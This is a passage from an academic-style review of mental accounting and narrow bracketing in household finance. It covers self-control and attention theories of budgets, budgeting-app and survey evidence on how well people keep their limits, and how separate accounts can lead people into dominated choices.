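Camara's theorem gives a reason for bracketing that does not depend on human psychology. It concerns how difficulty grows as problems get larger, so it does not imply that a problem with two components is hard. It also does not imply spending limits, because a person with a separable utility function can still compare the value of the last dollar spent in each category and move money to where it is worth more. Camara also showed that someone with limited computing power can sometimes do better by violating the axioms.

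### Telling the explanations apart

Both kinds of theory predict fixed or sticky totals for categories such as clothes and entertainment, so finding that people have budgets does not favour either. Galperti's theory predicts that budgets by category are most common among people who are slightly impatient, while theories based on attention predict that they are most common among people who are busy or find spending decisions difficult. Income is a poor guide to who belongs to either group. Kőszegi and Matějka cite evidence that poverty makes it harder to concentrate, but they also point out that someone on low wages gives up less pay by spending an hour thinking.

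Which goods share a budget is more informative. Kőszegi and Matějka expect close substitutes to share one, whether or not anyone overspends on them. Lian's consumer treats similar goods as if they were in one account, because one reminds her of the other. Galperti's Ann needs separate caps on goods that she wants at different times. Concert and theatre tickets would share a budget on the first two views, but on Galperti's they might have separate caps if Ann's enthusiasm for each varied independently.

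Average spending better distinguishes the wish to simplify from the wish for self-control. In Kőszegi and Matějka's main model, a person with a budget spends the right amount on average, because she sets it according to her usual tastes and errs only when they change. Lian's consumer also spends the right amount on average. A person who sets a budget to restrain herself chooses one that will often bind, so it will often seem too strict when she comes to spend. Heath and Soll found that people's budgets did seem too strict and led them to consume too little, and Galperti argued that the wish to simplify can't explain this. Heath and Soll's finding is the best evidence for self-control in this comparison, though it comes from questionnaires and depends on a judgement about how much people ought to have consumed.

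The clearest test would be to give a woman an adviser who kept track of every price and account for her and told her whenever a dollar would do more good elsewhere. If she had budgets only to avoid thinking, she would follow the advice and drop them. If she had them for self-control, she would want to keep them and might even ask the adviser to lock the accounts. Someone who was only short of attention would never pay for a lock. Simulations by Pretnar and colleagues suggest that real populations contain both kinds of people, since more frequent revision helped some to save more but led others to overspend, a few of them into debt.

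Neither Galperti's model nor Kőszegi and Matějka's explains why households treat food benefits differently from cash. In both, a dollar is the same wherever it comes from, and Kőszegi and Matějka say their model can't explain different responses to different sources of income. They think a related model of attention might. Of the theories discussed here, only the behavioural life-cycle hypothesis makes spending depend on the account in which money arrives, but its three accounts separate present from future money and don't distinguish food benefits from cash.

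### When joint evaluation takes only addition

People often isolate decisions even when combining them is easy, which we wouldn't expect if they did it to save effort. In Tversky and Kahneman's pair of decisions, anyone who took the sure $240 could work out the combined outcomes by adding $240 to each outcome of the gamble on the losses, but most people chose the dominated pair when the stakes were imaginary. The workers who decoded letters apparently did not even add 15 and 15. Most of Ellis and Freeman's subjects still bracketed narrowly when they looked at both parts of a decision.

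Lian acknowledges that people sometimes bracket narrowly even when both decisions are on the same page, and offers two explanations. Each decision may take so much effort that people still make it in a separate state of mind, or narrow bracketing may have causes he doesn't model. The first explanation is hard to accept for sums this small. If adding 15 and 15 is too much effort, the theory would predict narrow bracketing almost everywhere. It then couldn't explain why people bracket more broadly when decisions arrive together, as Redelmeier and Tversky found in 1992.

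A better defence is that people act out of habit. Kőszegi and Matějka think it more realistic that consumers find simple strategies by trial and error, and keep those that have worked, than that they calculate the best use of their attention each time. Someone who has learned to decide one thing at a time may keep doing so in a laboratory, where it costs her money. This is plausible, but it means that short experiments can't refute the theory. A test would have to give participants enough practice and feedback to form new habits.

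The experiments count most against Lian's claim that a single friction explains both narrow bracketing and mental accounts. They are less of a problem for Kőszegi and Matějka, whose theory is about why the total for a category stays fixed. People who fail to add two numbers in a laboratory might still have sensible reasons for a monthly clothes budget. The results don't favour the self-control explanation either, since combining two gambles took no willpower. They suggest that many people don't ask whether two decisions belong together, but a theory in which a person weighs the effort of thinking about a connection assumes that she has already noticed it.

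## What enforces a budget that nobody else polices?

In Galperti's example, Ann caps her clothes spending at $50 a week to keep herself from overspending, but she is free to abolish the cap. If she sees a coat she wants on Friday, nobody will stop her from buying it with her restaurant money. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, noted that economists had described mental accounts in detail without properly explaining why they work. A tempted person can always take cash from the wrong envelope and tell herself she will put it back. They were thinking of a household with one decision maker, such as a student or a single parent. Where two parents want different things, envelopes also let each of them check on the other.

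Many people believe that their budgets restrain them. Ameriks, Caplin and Leahy surveyed customers of TIAA-CREF, an American pension provider, and 37% said they set a detailed spending budget. Of these, 45% thought they would spend a great deal more without it. Theorists had mostly assumed such restraint. In a model by Fudenberg and Levine, for example, the impulsive self can spend only pocket cash because it cannot access other accounts.

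### The pain of missing a goal

In *Goals and bracketing under mental accounting*, Koch and Nafziger (2016) based their explanation on loss aversion. A goal creates an expectation, and falling short of it feels like a loss.

Suppose a student decides on Sunday how many hours to study in the coming week. Studying takes effort during the week and pays off later. Once the week begins, she multiplies the later benefits by β, the same measure of present bias as Ann's, so she would like to do less than she planned. But if she does less, she will also be disappointed with her results. The highest goal x that she will keep satisfies

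β(1 + ηλ)b′(x) = (1 + η)c′(x),

where b′(x) and c′(x) are the benefit and the cost of the last hour. The number η is the weight she gives to gains and losses relative to her expectations, and λ is how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. Shirking also spares her some effort that she expected to make, which she feels as a gain, so η appears on the right as well.

For example, suppose each hour of study brings a benefit of 10, and the cost of one more hour equals the number of hours she has already worked. On Sunday she would like to study for 10 hours. If β is 0.5 and she has no goal, she will stop after 5. With η at 1 and λ at 2.5, a goal can keep her working for up to 8.75 hours. A goal of 10 would not help, because she knows she would miss it and so would never come to expect it. It is a strong assumption that people are this realistic, but Koch and Nafziger (2021), in *Motivational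 Goal Bracketing with Non-rational Goals*, found that their main results hold without it.

The student might set one goal for two subjects instead of one for each. A combined goal makes disappointment rarer, because good luck in one subject can offset bad luck in the other. But for the same reason, it can weaken her incentive to work. Suppose her effort in a subject has an 80% chance of paying off and is otherwise wasted. If she has separate goals and shirks in one subject, she has a 64% chance of feeling a loss. With a combined goal, this falls to about 56%, because success in the other subject can make up for the shirking. In this version of the model, separate goals are better only if the chance that effort pays off is above a cut-off, which is always more than 50%. Koch and Nafziger therefore expect teachers to set daily goals for preparing lessons but to judge their research over longer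 periods.

A combined account also lets people trade one thing for another. Someone who counts crisps and dinners together can eat more crisps and make up for them with a healthy dinner, which a separate limit for snacks would prevent. If two goods tempt her equally, like crisps and chocolate, she has no reason to trade one for the other, and a single limit for both works as well as separate ones. This may be why people separate household expenses from entertainment but don't have an account for every item they buy. Galperti's reason for caps differs from this one because it applies even to equally tempting goods.

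The student could also cancel the goal before she misses it, or merge two accounts into one. In an extension of the model, Koch and Nafziger assume that lowering a goal hurts immediately, and that someone who merges two accounts still feels losses in the old ones. The parameter γ is the strength of this feeling relative to an immediate loss. In the example above, the student can hold herself to about 8.3 hours if γ is 0.2, but to only 5 if it is zero. So the explanation works only if people can't drop an expectation at will, which is more plausible for a goal set yesterday than for one set last year.

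Some evidence supports the theory. In *Motivational Goal Bracketing*, Nafziger and Koch report an online experiment in which people set themselves goals for a week of work, with no penalty for missing them. Those who set daily goals aimed for more work in total, and did more, than those who set a single goal for the week. The experiment concerned effort, not money, but Koch and Nafziger (2016) also studied budgets in *Correlates of Narrow Bracketing*. They found that people who chose a dominated pair of gambles, or ignored money they had already received, tended to score low on cognitive reflection, the habit of checking one's first answer. Narrow goals and narrow mental budgets did not seem to come from such errors, and Koch and Nafziger concluded that they are tools for self-control. Keeping a strict clothes budget may therefore have a different cause from considering gambles in isolation.

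### A lapse as a precedent

Bénabou and Tirole argue that breaking a rule damages a person's confidence in herself. People don't know exactly how strong their will is, and they can't accurately recall how strongly a past temptation affected them. They remember their actions more reliably, and they judge themselves by them. A woman who has raided her savings may decide that she is the sort of person who does that, and stop trying to save.

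In the model, she faces the same situation twice. Each time, she first decides whether to try to restrain herself and then, if she tries, whether to hold out once the craving comes. Suppose that not trying is worth 3 to her and trying but giving in is worth 4. Holding out is worth 12 before subtracting 4 for discomfort, so 8 overall. If she is weak-willed, the discomfort feels like 8.5 when it comes. That exceeds the 8 she would gain by holding out instead of giving in (12 minus 4), so she would give in if nothing else were at stake.

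Her confidence is also at stake. When she next decides whether to try, the easy option will tempt her and feel as if it were worth 5 and not 3. If ρ is the probability she gives to being strong-willed, she will try only if

8ρ + 4(1 − ρ) ≥ 5,

that is, if ρ is at least one quarter. If she remembers having given in, she will know that she is weak and won't try, so she will end up with 3 instead of 4. To avoid losing that 1, she is willing to bear the extra 0.5 of discomfort now, as long as she expects to remember a lapse more than half of the time. If her confidence is below one quarter to begin with, she will resist only some of the time or not try at all.

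This gives envelopes a purpose even though anyone can open them. Bénabou and Tirole regard them as memory aids, which make it harder to forget a lapse. They cite Dilip Soman's finding that people recalled their recent spending much better if they had written cheques than if they had used a credit card. Keeping a record can still work even if a woman who has lapsed would rather not write it down. If she normally records her successes, she will later take a blank page as a sign that she failed, and inventing a success may be more trouble than it is worth.

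Suppose a woman's boiler breaks and she considers paying for a new one out of her holiday fund. If she will be able to tell later that this was a real emergency, using the fund need not harm her confidence in her own willpower. Someone with enough of that confidence can then follow a flexible rule that allows for emergencies. But if she knows she can always find an excuse, the flexible rule stops working. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, weak-willed people then give in more often because they can blame circumstances, while strong-willed people become stricter and refuse even a justified exception because they might later mistake it for weakness.

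A rule without exceptions can do more good than harm if it makes a weak-willed person hold out on ordinary days, but it can also do only harm. Bénabou and Tirole call a rule compulsive when strong-willed people follow it even where holding out is not worth the discomfort, while weak-willed people give in anyway. Their examples include misers and workaholics, who are driven by the fear that they care too little about the future, though they may seem to care too much. The theory might also apply to Thaler's Mr. and Mrs. J, who borrowed to buy a car rather than touch their holiday-home savings. They may have worried that one sensible withdrawal would make the next, less sensible one easier.

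Some people apparently know that their rules are too strict. Kivetz and Simonson offered people a choice of prizes and found that about a quarter preferred a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, to cash of the same or greater value. They said they would have spent the cash on something practical like the rent.

The best evidence that people treat a choice as a precedent comes from an experiment by Kirby and Guastello. For each subject, they found a smaller sum of money that the subject would take today over a larger one in six days, but would pass up for the larger one if both were ten days further off. They then told the subjects that they would face the immediate choice five times, ten days apart, and could decide differently each time. A third of the subjects now waited for the larger sum. When the experimenters added that today's choice was the best guide to later ones, 46% waited,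 but the sample was too small to be sure that the remark made a difference. The result fits Bénabou and Tirole's theory, though it doesn't show that the subjects were worried about their willpower. As they acknowledge, no study had tested that directly.

### The threat of a binge

*Poverty and Self-Control* (Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin, 2015) explains personal rules without assuming that people forget anything or doubt their willpower. It treats a person as a series of selves, one for each period. Each self gives extra weight to the present and decides how much to spend and how much to leave to the next. A personal rule is a plan that every self wants to follow, given what the later selves will do if she breaks it. The later selves must also be willing to carry out that response, or it would be an empty threat.

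In a 2013 working paper with the same title, they proved that the worst credible response is usually very simple. The next self spends heavily for one period, and then the person returns to roughly the best rule she can sustain. This binge is a punishment because today's self wants tomorrow's self to save. Suppose that β is 0.5 and that tomorrow's self can either binge, which is worth 6 to her at once and 8 later, or save, which is worth 2 at once and 16 later. She halves whatever comes later, so each option is worth 10 to her and she is willing to binge. Today's self halves all of these amounts, because they all lie in her future, so the binge is worth 7 to her and saving is worth 9. To avoid losing that 2, she will resist any temptation worth less.

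Bénabou and Tirole had considered a theory of this kind and rejected it. They objected that a person could forgive herself and start again, and that too many different rules can survive in such a model. Bernheim and colleagues have a good answer to the first objection, because the self who carries out the punishment enjoys it and has little reason to call it off. The second objection still holds, since the theory shows which rules a person could keep but not which one she will adopt. The model also has only one pot of money. A similar threat could protect a limit on clothes, but the model doesn't explain why anyone would have such a limit.

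The threat is weaker for poor people. Someone who has already spent nearly everything she can get hold of can't harm herself much more by bingeing, so the prospect doesn't deter her. In the model, the strength of the threat depends on how large her assets are, including the value of her future income, compared with the lowest level to which she can run them down. Bernheim and colleagues showed that if present bias is neither too weak nor too strong, people with few assets will exhaust whatever they can spend, whichever rule they try to follow. People with enough assets can keep saving indefinitely.

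Locking money away can undermine a person's own rule. Suppose a woman can sustain a saving rule only if her assets are at least three times the minimum she could run them down to. She has 40 and could run it down to 10, so her rule works. If she puts 10 into an account that she can't touch, the minimum rises to 20, and her assets are now only twice as large. She will gradually spend everything outside the account. Bernheim and colleagues therefore expect poorer people to want such accounts, and better-off people to avoid them even when they want to save. This might explain why economists have found so little demand for them in rich countries. Bénabou and Tirole also warn against outside controls, but for a different reason. A child whose parents always restrain her never finds out whether she could have restrained herself, and as an adult she may not try.

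For people who start with little, Bernheim and colleagues suggest an account that locks up savings until they reach a target and then releases all of them. Their case for it rests on simulations in which people's needs vary unpredictably. In the basic model, savers would do better to commit to each contribution one period ahead.

### A price for moving money

These theories suggest why moving money between accounts might hurt, but not how far apart the accounts can drift before someone moves it. Bayraktar and Han model this decision with a penalty on transfers. Their investor has several goals, each with a target, a deadline and its own portfolio, and she tries to keep the shortfalls small, especially for the most important goals. She can move money between a main portfolio and any of the others. Each dollar she moves adds a penalty to the total she is trying to minimise, but doesn't reduce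 her wealth as a broker's fee would. The penalty can depend on the direction, so that taking money from the tuition fund for a holiday hurts more than the reverse.

She moves money only when the gain exceeds the penalty. Let m_i be the marginal value of money in portfolio i and m_main its marginal value in the main portfolio. If τ_in is the penalty for moving a dollar into portfolio i and τ_out the penalty for moving one out, then

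−τ_out ≤ m_i − m_main ≤ τ_in.

With zero penalties she in effect has one portfolio, and with infinite penalties each portfolio is sealed off from the others. With penalties in between, the marginal values can differ, but only within this band.

The accounts can affect each other even when no money moves between them. The investor's mix of shares in one portfolio depends on how much is in the other, and a portfolio with a surplus can hold shares that offset the risks of one that is short. She may also keep a surplus in the account for an important goal until the goal's deadline is near, in case she needs it there.

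A simpler example, which does not come from Bayraktar and Han's paper, shows how the penalty works. Suppose a woman's utility is ln f + ln l, where f is the money in her food account and l the money in her leisure account. She has 70 in the first and 30 in the second. Another unit of food money is worth 1/70 to her, or about 0.014, and another unit of leisure money is worth 1/30, or about 0.033. The difference is about 0.019. If moving a unit costs her 0.02, she moves nothing. If it costs 0.01, she moves t units, where

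1/(30 + t) − 1/(70 − t) = 0.01.

This gives t of about 8.2, leaving her 61.8 for food and 38.2 for leisure. If moving money costs nothing, she moves 20 units and has 50 in each account.

With a reluctance of 0.01, she would also leave alone any division from 61.8/38.2 to 38.2/61.8. So two people with the same tastes, total and reluctance could keep their money divided differently for years just because they started from different budgets.

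Hastings and Shapiro's figures for food benefits imply that moving a dollar out of the food account hurts about as much as losing 22 cents of food money. At that rate, this woman would move about 15 of the 20 units.

The measure assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a transfer. The woman could avoid the penalty by calling a restaurant meal "food" and paying for it from the food account. Her leisure spending would then rise without any money moving between the accounts. Experiments would have to show how often people relabel expenses this way. Treating the penalty as constant also leaves out mood. If she is much less reluctant to move money on a Friday evening than on a Monday morning, she may move none on some days and move it almost freely on others.

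In Koch and Nafziger's theory, a larger shortfall hurts more, so a penalty for each unit moved is a reasonable approximation. In the other two theories, the harm comes from the precedent set by breaking the rule at all, and a small breach can do as much harm as a large one. Suppose that any transfer, whatever its size, lowers the woman's utility by 0.1. Moving 20 units raises her utility by about 0.17 before the penalty, so she moves all 20. If the penalty is 0.2, she moves nothing. She would never stop at 8.2 units, as she does when the penalty applies to each unit. If Bénabou and Tirole are right, the penalty also shrinks after the first breach, because someone who has already decided that she is weak-willed has less confidence left to protect.

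## How firmly are budgets kept?

To find out how well people keep their budgets, a researcher needs to know both the limits they set and how much they then spent. Surveys usually record only the limits, and bank data usually show only the spending. Budgeting apps can supply both, because users enter their limits and the app reads their transactions.

### Budgets compared with bank records

In *The Influence of Budgets on Consumer Spending*, Lukas and Howard (2021) used 2014 to 2016 records from Money Dashboard, a British app that shows people all their bank accounts and cards in one place. They studied about 2,500 monthly budgets for eating and drinking out, 2,600 for groceries and 1,100 for fuel. The app sent no alerts when a user neared a limit, and half of the users logged in four times a month or less, so any restraint had to come from the users.

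In the month after setting a budget, users exceeded it by an average of £56.50 for eating out and £63.48 for groceries, but they still spent less than before. The averages imply that people with a budget for eating out had been spending about £248 a month, set a limit of about £153 and then spent about £210. They made roughly 40% of the cut they had planned, while people with a grocery budget made about 28% of theirs.

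In the first month, users spent 15% less on eating out than before they had a budget, and by the sixth month 29% less. For groceries the reduction grew from 7% to 12%, though users were still over their limits in both categories. Some of the initial drop would have happened anyway if people tend to set a budget after an expensive month, but that would not explain a decline that continued for half a year. Users with budgets also cut back more than similar users without them. Lukas and Howard matched the two groups on income, age, sex, country and how often they logged in, but not on earlier spending, so an expensive month before the budget could still explain some of the difference.

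Users with larger budgets spent more, but the difference in spending was smaller than the difference in budgets. A user whose limit for eating out was £1 higher than another's spent 28p more on average, after adjustment for income, age and similar differences. The figure was 57p for groceries and 30p for fuel. If everyone had spent exactly what they budgeted, each figure would have been £1.

Lukas and Howard expected people to break their budgets most in categories where an occasional large bill raises the average. People plan for a usual month and treat a birthday dinner as a one-off. After an adjustment for price changes, users overspent by 34% on eating out, where spending was most uneven, by 24% on groceries and not at all on fuel. Three categories are too few to test the idea, since restaurants differ from petrol stations in many other ways. The adjustment for fuel is also doubtful.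 Users spent 15.9% less on fuel than they had budgeted, close to the 15.6% fall in fuel prices, but that fall took three years and the budgets were only a month old, so the match is probably a coincidence.

Experiments support the main result. The 2021 paper also included a spending diary study that randomly assigned people to forecast a relatively high or low budget. The published version, *The influence of budgets on consumer spending* (Lukas and Howard, 2023), added a field experiment with members of a Canadian credit union. Lukas and Howard concluded that people set wildly optimistic budgets but still spend less because of them. Impulsive people exceeded their limits by more, mainly because they set lower limits, not because they spent more. A broken budget is therefore poor evidence of a weak will, although in Bénabou and Tirole's theory people judge themselves by just this kind of evidence.

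Not every app has had this effect. Irrational Labs, a behavioural consultancy, found that a budgeting feature made people use an app more but left their finances no better or worse overall. Users spent about $30 more in the categories they had budgeted for than in other categories, even after adjustment for their usual spending. They may have set budgets where they expected to overspend, so the budgets may not have caused the extra spending.

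Compliance may be weak partly because people don't check their spending. The CFPB's *Consumer Insights on Managing Spending* reports that even people with a budget seldom compare their spending with it. Money Dashboard users who logged in more often spent less, but this may be because careful people do both. Irrational Labs found that frequent checking made no difference.

### What people do after overspending

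*How consumers budget* (Zhang, Sussman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 3,826 American adults. About two thirds said they kept a budget, and more than 90% of these budgeters divided theirs into categories. Over 87% said they would adjust their spending or their limits if they exceeded the limit for one category.

Among people who kept their budgets in writing or online, Zhang and colleagues found that 62% would respond to overspending in one category by cutting another, 26% would change their limits for the next period and 10% would do nothing. Most of these people, then, would move money between categories, which keeps the total budget intact.

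Asked what they would do if they overspent their total budget, 54% said they would change the budget amounts, for example by saving less, and 36% would work more. Only 1% would give up budgeting. Zhang and colleagues counted roughly 90% of all budgeters as adjusting, but the question didn't offer "do nothing" as an answer, so the figure means little. The question about underspending did offer that option, and more than 64% chose it. Zhang and colleagues took this difference as a sign that people use budgets to restrain themselves and not just to keep track, but the difference in answer options must account for some of it.

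These are answers about imagined situations, and people may be less conscientious in practice. Zhang and colleagues also had records from an Australian bank, but not the customers' budgets. Of 96,411 customers with at least two cards, 11% had a card on which at least 95% of the spending fell into a single category, such as groceries or transport. Over half had a card on which one category made up at least 50%. Some of these people presumably reserve a card for one kind of spending. But a rarely used card can also look specialised by chance, and someone with several cards is more likely to have one that does.

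### Which category pays

The psychologist Daniel Bartels took his family out for burgers, expecting to pay $50 or $60, but paid $90. The journalist Rebecca Stropoli reports that he immediately decided to cook on Friday instead of ordering in as usual. It didn't occur to him to spend less on clothes or gifts.

Fei, Bartels and Zhang (2024), in *Consumers’ Mental Representation of Expenditures*, tested whether other people react in the same way. They first had participants sort 64 cards, each naming an expense such as rent, shampoo or cinema tickets, into groups. Participants then merged similar groups into larger ones and split the original groups into smaller ones. The distance between two expenses ranged from 1, if a participant put them in the same smallest group, to 4, if she never put them together. Participants largely agreed on these distances. Some repeated the task three months later,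 and their answers were closer to their own earlier ones than to other people's.

In one study, 161 participants imagined spending 30% over budget on an item such as a meal out. They then rated how much they would change their spending on four other items, one at each distance from the first in their own sorting. They planned somewhat larger cuts for closer, more similar items. The average cut was 0.78 points on a seven-point scale, and each step away reduced it by about 0.1 points. At that rate, people would cut the most distant item about two thirds as much as the closest one.

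In a further study, Fei and colleagues found that distance still predicted the size of the cut after they adjusted for how far participants thought one item could replace or complement another. Without this adjustment, substitution could be a simpler explanation, because similar items are often substitutes. For example, someone who has had an expensive burger may just want less takeaway.

Fei and colleagues think that people nest smaller accounts inside larger ones, such as breakfast food inside food. This would explain how someone can break a budget and still keep the larger one that contains it. Bartels overspent on restaurants but, at least in his plans for the week, balanced his larger account for meals that nobody at home had to cook.

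When participants imagined spending less than planned, they raised their other spending by an average of only 0.07 points, compared with a cut of 0.78 points after overspending. Since the scale was the same in both directions, this is better evidence of asymmetry than the survey answers.

Fei and colleagues also analysed how households responded to discounts, using records of about 6.5 million real shopping trips from 2008 to 2019. When an item was discounted, households spent about 4.2% more on a second item that people consider similar to it, and about 2.1% more on a dissimilar one. For detergent, toilet paper was the similar item and coffee the dissimilar one. Shoppers seem to have spent part of their savings on similar items, much as Hastings and Shapiro found with petrol. However, Fei and colleagues could not observe how shops planned their promotions, and a shop that discounts toilet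 paper and detergent in the same week would produce the same result. Nobody has yet used such records to show that households make up for overspending by cutting back in similar categories.

### Expenses that fit more than one account

A person can also stay within her limits by relabelling an expense, for example by counting a restaurant meal as food once her entertainment money has run out. Amar Cheema and Dilip Soman called this malleable mental accounting in a 2006 paper. In their experiments, people were more willing to pay for something they could assign to either of two accounts than for something that clearly belonged to one. When they had a choice of account, they classified the expense in whichever way justified the purchase.

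Relabelling could explain some of the overspending in the Money Dashboard records. The app sorted payments automatically, so a restaurant bill counted as eating out even if the user thought of the meal as a birthday present for her sister. By her own count, she might have kept to her eating-out budget. How often this happens is unknown, because an app can't record which account a person had in mind.

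More categories give people more room for such excuses. Anastasiya Pocheptsova Ghosh and Huang tested several ways to stop users of budgeting apps from spending faster as the budget period went on. Most helped, but dividing one large budget into several small ones raised total spending. The researchers guessed that people had excused overspending in one category by expecting to make up for it in another. This fits the survey, in which most people with a written budget said they would cut another category. If people don't make those cuts, each exception raises their total spending.

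Money left in a budget can have a similar effect. Finextra's *Budgeting apps can encourage users to overspend rather than save* reports that the extra spending was greatest near the end of the period, when users could see most clearly how much they had left. This conflicts with the survey, in which most people said they would leave a surplus alone. Perhaps people spend some of the surplus before the month ends and would leave alone whatever remained.

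Parthasarathy Krishnamurthy and Sonja Prokopec studied when budgets restrain consumption. They asked some people to set themselves an allowance of sweet treats and compared their choices with those of people who had no allowance. According to ESSEC Knowledge's *Mental Budgets as Instruments of Self-Control*, a summary of their 2010 paper, the allowance reduced consumption only if people were also thinking about why they wanted to avoid sweets. Otherwise, people may treat an allowance of two desserts a week as permission to eat two. The allowance also had to be in units that people could check. A calorie limit had no effect when the product information left out calories. Even then, most people needed an outside recommendation, such as a normal daily amount, although those generally inclined to guard against bad outcomes did not.

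A budget for a single purchase can also act as permission to spend. BYU News' *Budgeting backfires* describes six experiments in which shoppers who first thought about a price limit for something like a television or a mattress spent more. Unlike a monthly budget, such a limit doesn't count past purchases, so it can't run out.

The evidence suggests that people break their budgets in systematic ways. They plan for too little spending and treat unusual expenses as exceptions. They assign an ambiguous expense to whichever category has room, and when they acknowledge that they have overspent, they prefer to recover the money from a similar category. If they broke their budgets at random, they would underspend about as often as they overspent, and the money would come from any category. A single transfer cost for all accounts is therefore too simple. The cost seems to be low between similar accounts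 and close to zero for an expense that plausibly belongs to both.

### Looser and tighter restrictions

If people don't fully keep budgets that only they enforce, stricter accounts might help. Two experiments that varied how strict the accounts were seem to have produced conflicting results.

Dean Karlan and Leigh Linden worked with 136 primary schools in Uganda, some of which let pupils save small sums for school supplies. In one version of the programme, pupils got their savings back at the end of the term as vouchers that could buy only supplies. In the other, they got cash that was meant for supplies but that they could spend on anything. Pupils saved more in the cash version. Where the researchers also held meetings with parents, families in the cash version bought more school supplies, and pupils' test scores rose by just over 0.1 standard deviations. The voucher version had no detectable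 effect on purchases of supplies or on test scores.

John Beshears and colleagues (2020) gave members of an American survey panel money to divide between an ordinary account and one that discouraged early withdrawals. When both paid the same interest, people put more into the second account the stricter it was. They put in about 39% of the money if the penalty for early withdrawal was 10%, about 45% if it was 20%, and about 56% if they could not withdraw early at all. This is what one would expect from people who know they will be tempted. When the restricted account paid more interest, its strictness made little difference, probably because it then also attracted people who wanted the interest and not the restriction.

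The two results are compatible because the participants faced different choices. The Americans had already received the money and had to save it, so they could choose only where to put it. They also had an ordinary account beside the strict one, so they could lock up part of the money and keep the rest for emergencies. The Ugandan pupils had to bring their own coins, and in the voucher schools the programme offered no more flexible way to save. A pupil who disliked the vouchers could keep her money.

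A restriction therefore affects both how much money people put into an account and how much of it they later use as they intended. Suppose people put $20 into a strict account and spend all of it on school supplies, but put $50 into a loose account and spend $30 of it on supplies. The loose account pays for more supplies even though 40% of its money is spent on other things. Beshears and colleagues mainly measured how much people put in, among participants who had no choice about taking part, whereas Karlan and Linden measured the combined result among people who could choose whether to take part.

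The American accounts also differed from the vouchers in limiting when people could have their money rather than what they could buy with it. A date is hard to reinterpret, but a limit on purchases, as with food benefits, may have no effect if parents would have bought the exercise books anyway. The cash version in Uganda relied only on a label, which seems to have worked best where parents had also heard what the money was for.

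## How can an agent with separate accounts lose money?

Keeping separate accounts can lead a person to choose a dominated option, expose her to a money pump or make her miss a gain. A trader would have to know and control different things to profit from each, though economists sometimes take any of them as proof that others could exploit her.

### Paying $10 to swap one risk for another

In Tversky and Kahneman's two decisions, most people preferred a sure $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. The other two options combined carry the same chances of a net gain and a net loss, but the gain is $10 larger and the loss $10 smaller.

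The first gamble is worth $250 on average, so someone who takes $240 instead gives up $10 for certainty. The second gamble is the first with $1,000 subtracted from each outcome, so it carries the same risk and has an average of −$750. If she then chooses it over a sure loss of $750, she accepts the same risk she gave up $10 to avoid, and gets nothing in return.

A trader could make a certain $10 from someone who keeps separate accounts. Suppose a woman owns a ticket with a 25% chance of paying $1,000 and owes a $750 bill. The trader buys the ticket for $240. Separately, he pays her bill in return for a promise of $1,000 if the ticket loses. He has spent $990 and will receive $1,000 whatever happens, from the ticket if it wins and from her if it doesn't. To do this, he has to know that she is cautious about gains and bold about losses, and keep her from considering the two offers together.

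### Almost any attitude to risk will do

Rabin and Weizsäcker, in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, proved that people can make this kind of mistake without being cautious about gains and bold about losses. Their theorem uses the risk premium, which is a gamble's average value minus the sure amount a person likes equally well. Suppose adding the same sum to every outcome of some gamble changes a narrow bracketer's risk premium by more than d dollars. Then there are two independent decisions, each between a gamble and a sure amount, in which she will choose a combination worse by d dollars than another available one.

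To construct the two decisions in the proof, suppose a coin toss for $0 or $100 is worth $40 to the agent, and the same toss with $1,000 added to both outcomes is worth $1,048. Her risk premiums are $10 and $2, so she minds the risk less when the sums are larger. A trader offers her $41 instead of the first toss and $1,047 instead of the second. She takes the $41 and keeps the second toss, which leaves her with $1,041 or $1,141. If she had kept the first toss and taken the $1,047, she would have had $1,047 or $1,147. She loses $6, which is the $8 difference between her risk premiums minus the $1 by which she prefers her choice in each decision. The trader can bring her loss as close to $8 as he wants by making those $1 margins smaller.

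The argument assumes only that a person can rank all gambles, prefers more money to less and, for each gamble, values some sure amount equally. She need not follow expected utility theory. She avoids the loss only if her risk premium never changes when the same sum is added to every outcome. For people who follow expected utility theory, this means constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), under which, as noted above, narrow bracketing of independent risks costs nothing. Economists widely agree that CARA is not the best description of how people treat risk.

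Even an agent with CARA can lose money by judging gambles separately when the gambles depend on each other. Suppose a cautious woman owns one ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads and another that pays $100 if the same coin lands tails. A trader offers her $45 for each. Each ticket alone is worth $50 on average, so she may well accept both offers. If she does, she has sold a certain $100 for $90. The trader needs to know only that she dislikes risk and thinks about one ticket at a time. Rabin and Weizsäcker use a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti to show that any narrow bracketer who isn't indifferent to risk will choose a dominated combination from some series of linked gambles.

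The same neglect can stop people from buying insurance. In the narrow bracketing experiment in *Too risky to hedge*, some subjects already had a chance of winning €10 and could buy a lottery that paid off exactly when they would otherwise win nothing, so buying it made the €10 certain. A broad bracketer should be willing to pay more for such a lottery the more cautious she is, but a cautious narrow bracketer sees only another gamble and offers less.

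Rabin and Weizsäcker also calculated how much a narrow bracketer can lose on independent gambles. They compared her utility curve with the closest CARA curve over a range of outcomes and measured the largest gap between the two in dollars. Some pair of decisions within that range will cost her at least that much, or arbitrarily close to it. For the average preferences they estimated from a survey, with outcomes between a loss of $1,550 and a gain of $2,500, the gap was about $183. This figure is a lower bound on the worst possible mistake, and a trader would have to know her utility curve well to find the decisions that produce such a loss. With most commonly used utility functions, the gap grows without limit as the range widens, but Rabin and Weizsäcker doubted that people would consider very large sums in isolation.

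A person who brackets only partially can still lose money. If she gives any weight to the isolated gambles, and her attitude to risk is not CARA (constant absolute risk aversion), some pair of decisions will lead her to a dominated combination. The proof shows only that such a pair exists, and the loss may be tiny if the weight is small.

### How often people make the mistake

To see whether people make this mistake with their own money, Rabin and Weizsäcker ran Tversky and Kahneman's problem in London with 190 people, mostly students. They replaced $1,000 with £10 and told participants a day in advance that they would receive £22 for coming, so that losses would feel more like real losses. Of the 53 people who made the two decisions for real money, 28% chose the dominated pair. Among those who received only the fixed fee, 34% chose it, and 54% did when the imaginary sums were a hundred times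 larger. Another 45 people chose among the four combined gambles for real money, and none picked the dominated one.

The figure of 28% understates how many people considered the decisions separately. Another 40% took both gambles. That combination is not dominated, but it is what a narrow bracketer who likes gambling would choose.

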